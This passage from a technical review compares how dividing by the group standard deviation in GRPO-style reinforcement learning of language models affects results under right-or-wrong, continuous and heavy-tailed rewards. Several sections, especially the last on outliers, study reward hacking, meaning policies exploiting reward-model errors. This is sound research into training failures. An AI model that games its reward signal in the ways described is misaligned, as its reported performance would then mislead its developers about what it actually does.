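With right-or-wrong rewards, the choice of normalization often makes little difference. *Magistral* (2025) compared group normalization, normalization over a small batch and no normalization, and found no significant difference in test performance or in how response length grew. In Hou's experiments with groups of eight, four variants of GRPO reached average accuracies between 0.497 and 0.537 after 80 steps. Dr. GRPO beat the standard version's 0.526 by 0.003 in one run and 0.018 in another, but these differences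 are no larger than the variation between runs.

This fits the arithmetic in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. In a group of eight right-or-wrong rewards with at least one of each, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5. Dividing by it therefore changes the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51, but for reward model scores this factor has no such limit.

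Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with eight answers to each of 128 problems per step. Dropping the division by the standard deviation improved stability and accuracy on easy problems, where the rewards soon became nearly identical, and made little difference on hard ones. It is not entirely clear which normalization they changed, because the formula subtracts a group mean while a figure caption refers to batch-level normalization. Under batch-level normalization, an advantage can reach 32 in a batch of 1,024 responses, so a few wrong answers among many right ones could destabilize training much more than under GRPO. In a separate comparison that subtracted the group mean, dividing by the batch standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group standard deviation.

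Hu and colleagues also report better results with a version of REINFORCE++ that divides by a batch-wide standard deviation. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this version averaged 24.1% accuracy on mathematics problems solved with Python tools, compared with 22.6% for GRPO. This version also changed the form of the KL penalty, so the batch-wide standard deviation may not account for the whole difference.

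Dropping the division can also hurt training. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Over five runs, GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time on average, while GRPO without the division never produced it. Average accuracy was similar, at 30.2% and 29.3%. Standardizing each reward separately before adding them gave 81% correct format and 32.8% accuracy. With several rewards, some rescaling may be necessary to keep one from dominating another.

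#### Continuous rewards

Few published runs test the division with scores from a pairwise-trained reward model. In the clearest comparison, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight responses per prompt scored by Athene-RM-8B. They tried the quality score alone and multiplied by one of two measures of how much a response differed from the rest of its group. The table gives win rates, judged by GPT-4o, on AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) and on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard.

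| Reward | AlpacaEval, divided | AlpacaEval, not divided | Arena-Hard, divided | Arena-Hard, not divided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Dropping the division helped in five of the six comparisons but had little effect in the same team's mathematics runs, which used right-or-wrong rewards. The first row is the cleanest evidence, because in the other two a response's reward depends on the rest of its group. Gao, Shi and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on the group in this way, subtracting the group mean changes what the policy is trained to do, even without division.

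Even the first row warrants caution, because each setting seems to rest on a single training run and the uncertainty intervals for the two Arena-Hard results overlap slightly. Removing the division also changes the reward's overall strength relative to the KL penalty. Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation instead would have kept that strength similar and isolated the effect of prompt weighting.

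Hu and colleagues ran another experiment with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on about 700,000 human preferences. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 46.8 on a chat benchmark after GRPO with four responses per prompt, and 46.7 after REINFORCE++ with one. Reward and KL divergence rose faster under GRPO, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a sign of reward hacking. The two runs differed in the number of responses, the mean subtracted and the handling of the KL penalty as well as the standard deviation, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

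Two other experiments used continuous rewards that didn't come from pairwise training:

- *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used graded rewards and compared GRPO's division with multiplying centred rewards by 6. The fixed factor led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward. For rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 the top advantage is 3 with the fixed factor, and for 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 it is 0.3. GRPO gives 1.22 in both cases. The result concerns the training reward, so it doesn't show that people would prefer the responses.
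- *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* trained models to recommend items, with the fraction of about 40 people who had named an item as the reward. Under group normalization, an item that one person named can get the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. One 3-billion-parameter run diverged after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. But with a control on response length, a 2-billion-parameter model trained normally, and there group normalization did better than a batch-wide scale.

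For image generation, Wang, Li and colleagues replace scores with win rates. A second model compares every pair of images in a group, and the fraction of comparisons an image wins becomes its reward. This reduced reward hacking and raised the overall score on their benchmark by 5.84%. However, the method still divides by the group's standard deviation. If the second model ranks eight images consistently, their advantages run from -1.53 to 1.53 however similar the images are. The improvement therefore probably comes from more reliable comparisons, not from giving near-ties less weight.

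These runs suggest that dividing by the group's standard deviation is a poor default for a single noisy, continuous reward. One clean comparison with a pairwise-trained reward model is not enough to estimate how much this division usually hurts results.

### Outliers over many updates

Heavy-tailed scores can allow a policy to reach an enormous average score with almost no KL divergence. Dividing by the group's standard deviation caps the advantages, which limits how much a single outlier can move training toward such a policy. With eight responses, an outlier that scores 1,000 while the rest score 0 gets an advantage of 875 if we only centre the scores and 2.65 if we also divide by the standard deviation.

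But the advantage is still positive, so each time the policy samples the outlier, the update makes that response more likely. Suppose a rare response to a prompt gets a very high score by mistake and all other responses tie. The policy has one adjustable number, the log-odds of producing the rare response, and trains with a learning rate of 0.1 and groups of eight. Under the average GRPO update, the response's probability rises from 0.1% to 10% in about 3,800 steps. Starting from 1%, it takes about 370. In this simplified model, the speed of the rise depends on how often the policy samples the outlier, and both figures are the same whether the response scores 10 or a billion.

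Larger groups make this faster. A group of 64 has a 6% chance of including a response that occurs once in 1,000 samples, compared with 0.8% for a group of eight. The ceiling on normalized scores is also three times as high in the larger group. For a very rare outlier, the average push per step is about three times as large.

The theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* assume a fixed reward with a KL penalty, so they don't establish what happens under GRPO, whose effective reward changes with the policy. The harmful policies in those proofs produce responses that score about $t$ with probability $1/t$. This raises the average score by about 1 but raises the standard deviation to about $\sqrt t$. For $t = 1{,}000$, the gain is only about 0.03 of the new standard deviation. Group normalization may therefore remove much of the incentive to produce ever rarer responses with more extreme scores. This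 is an inference from the formulas, and testing it would require training against a reward with a known heavy-tailed error.

Reward hacking doesn't require extreme scores. In the image experiments, every advantage was below the ceiling and the scores within a group were close together, yet the images got worse as their scores rose. A small error that consistently favours the same feature can move the policy a long way over thousands of updates, and bounding each update doesn't correct the error.
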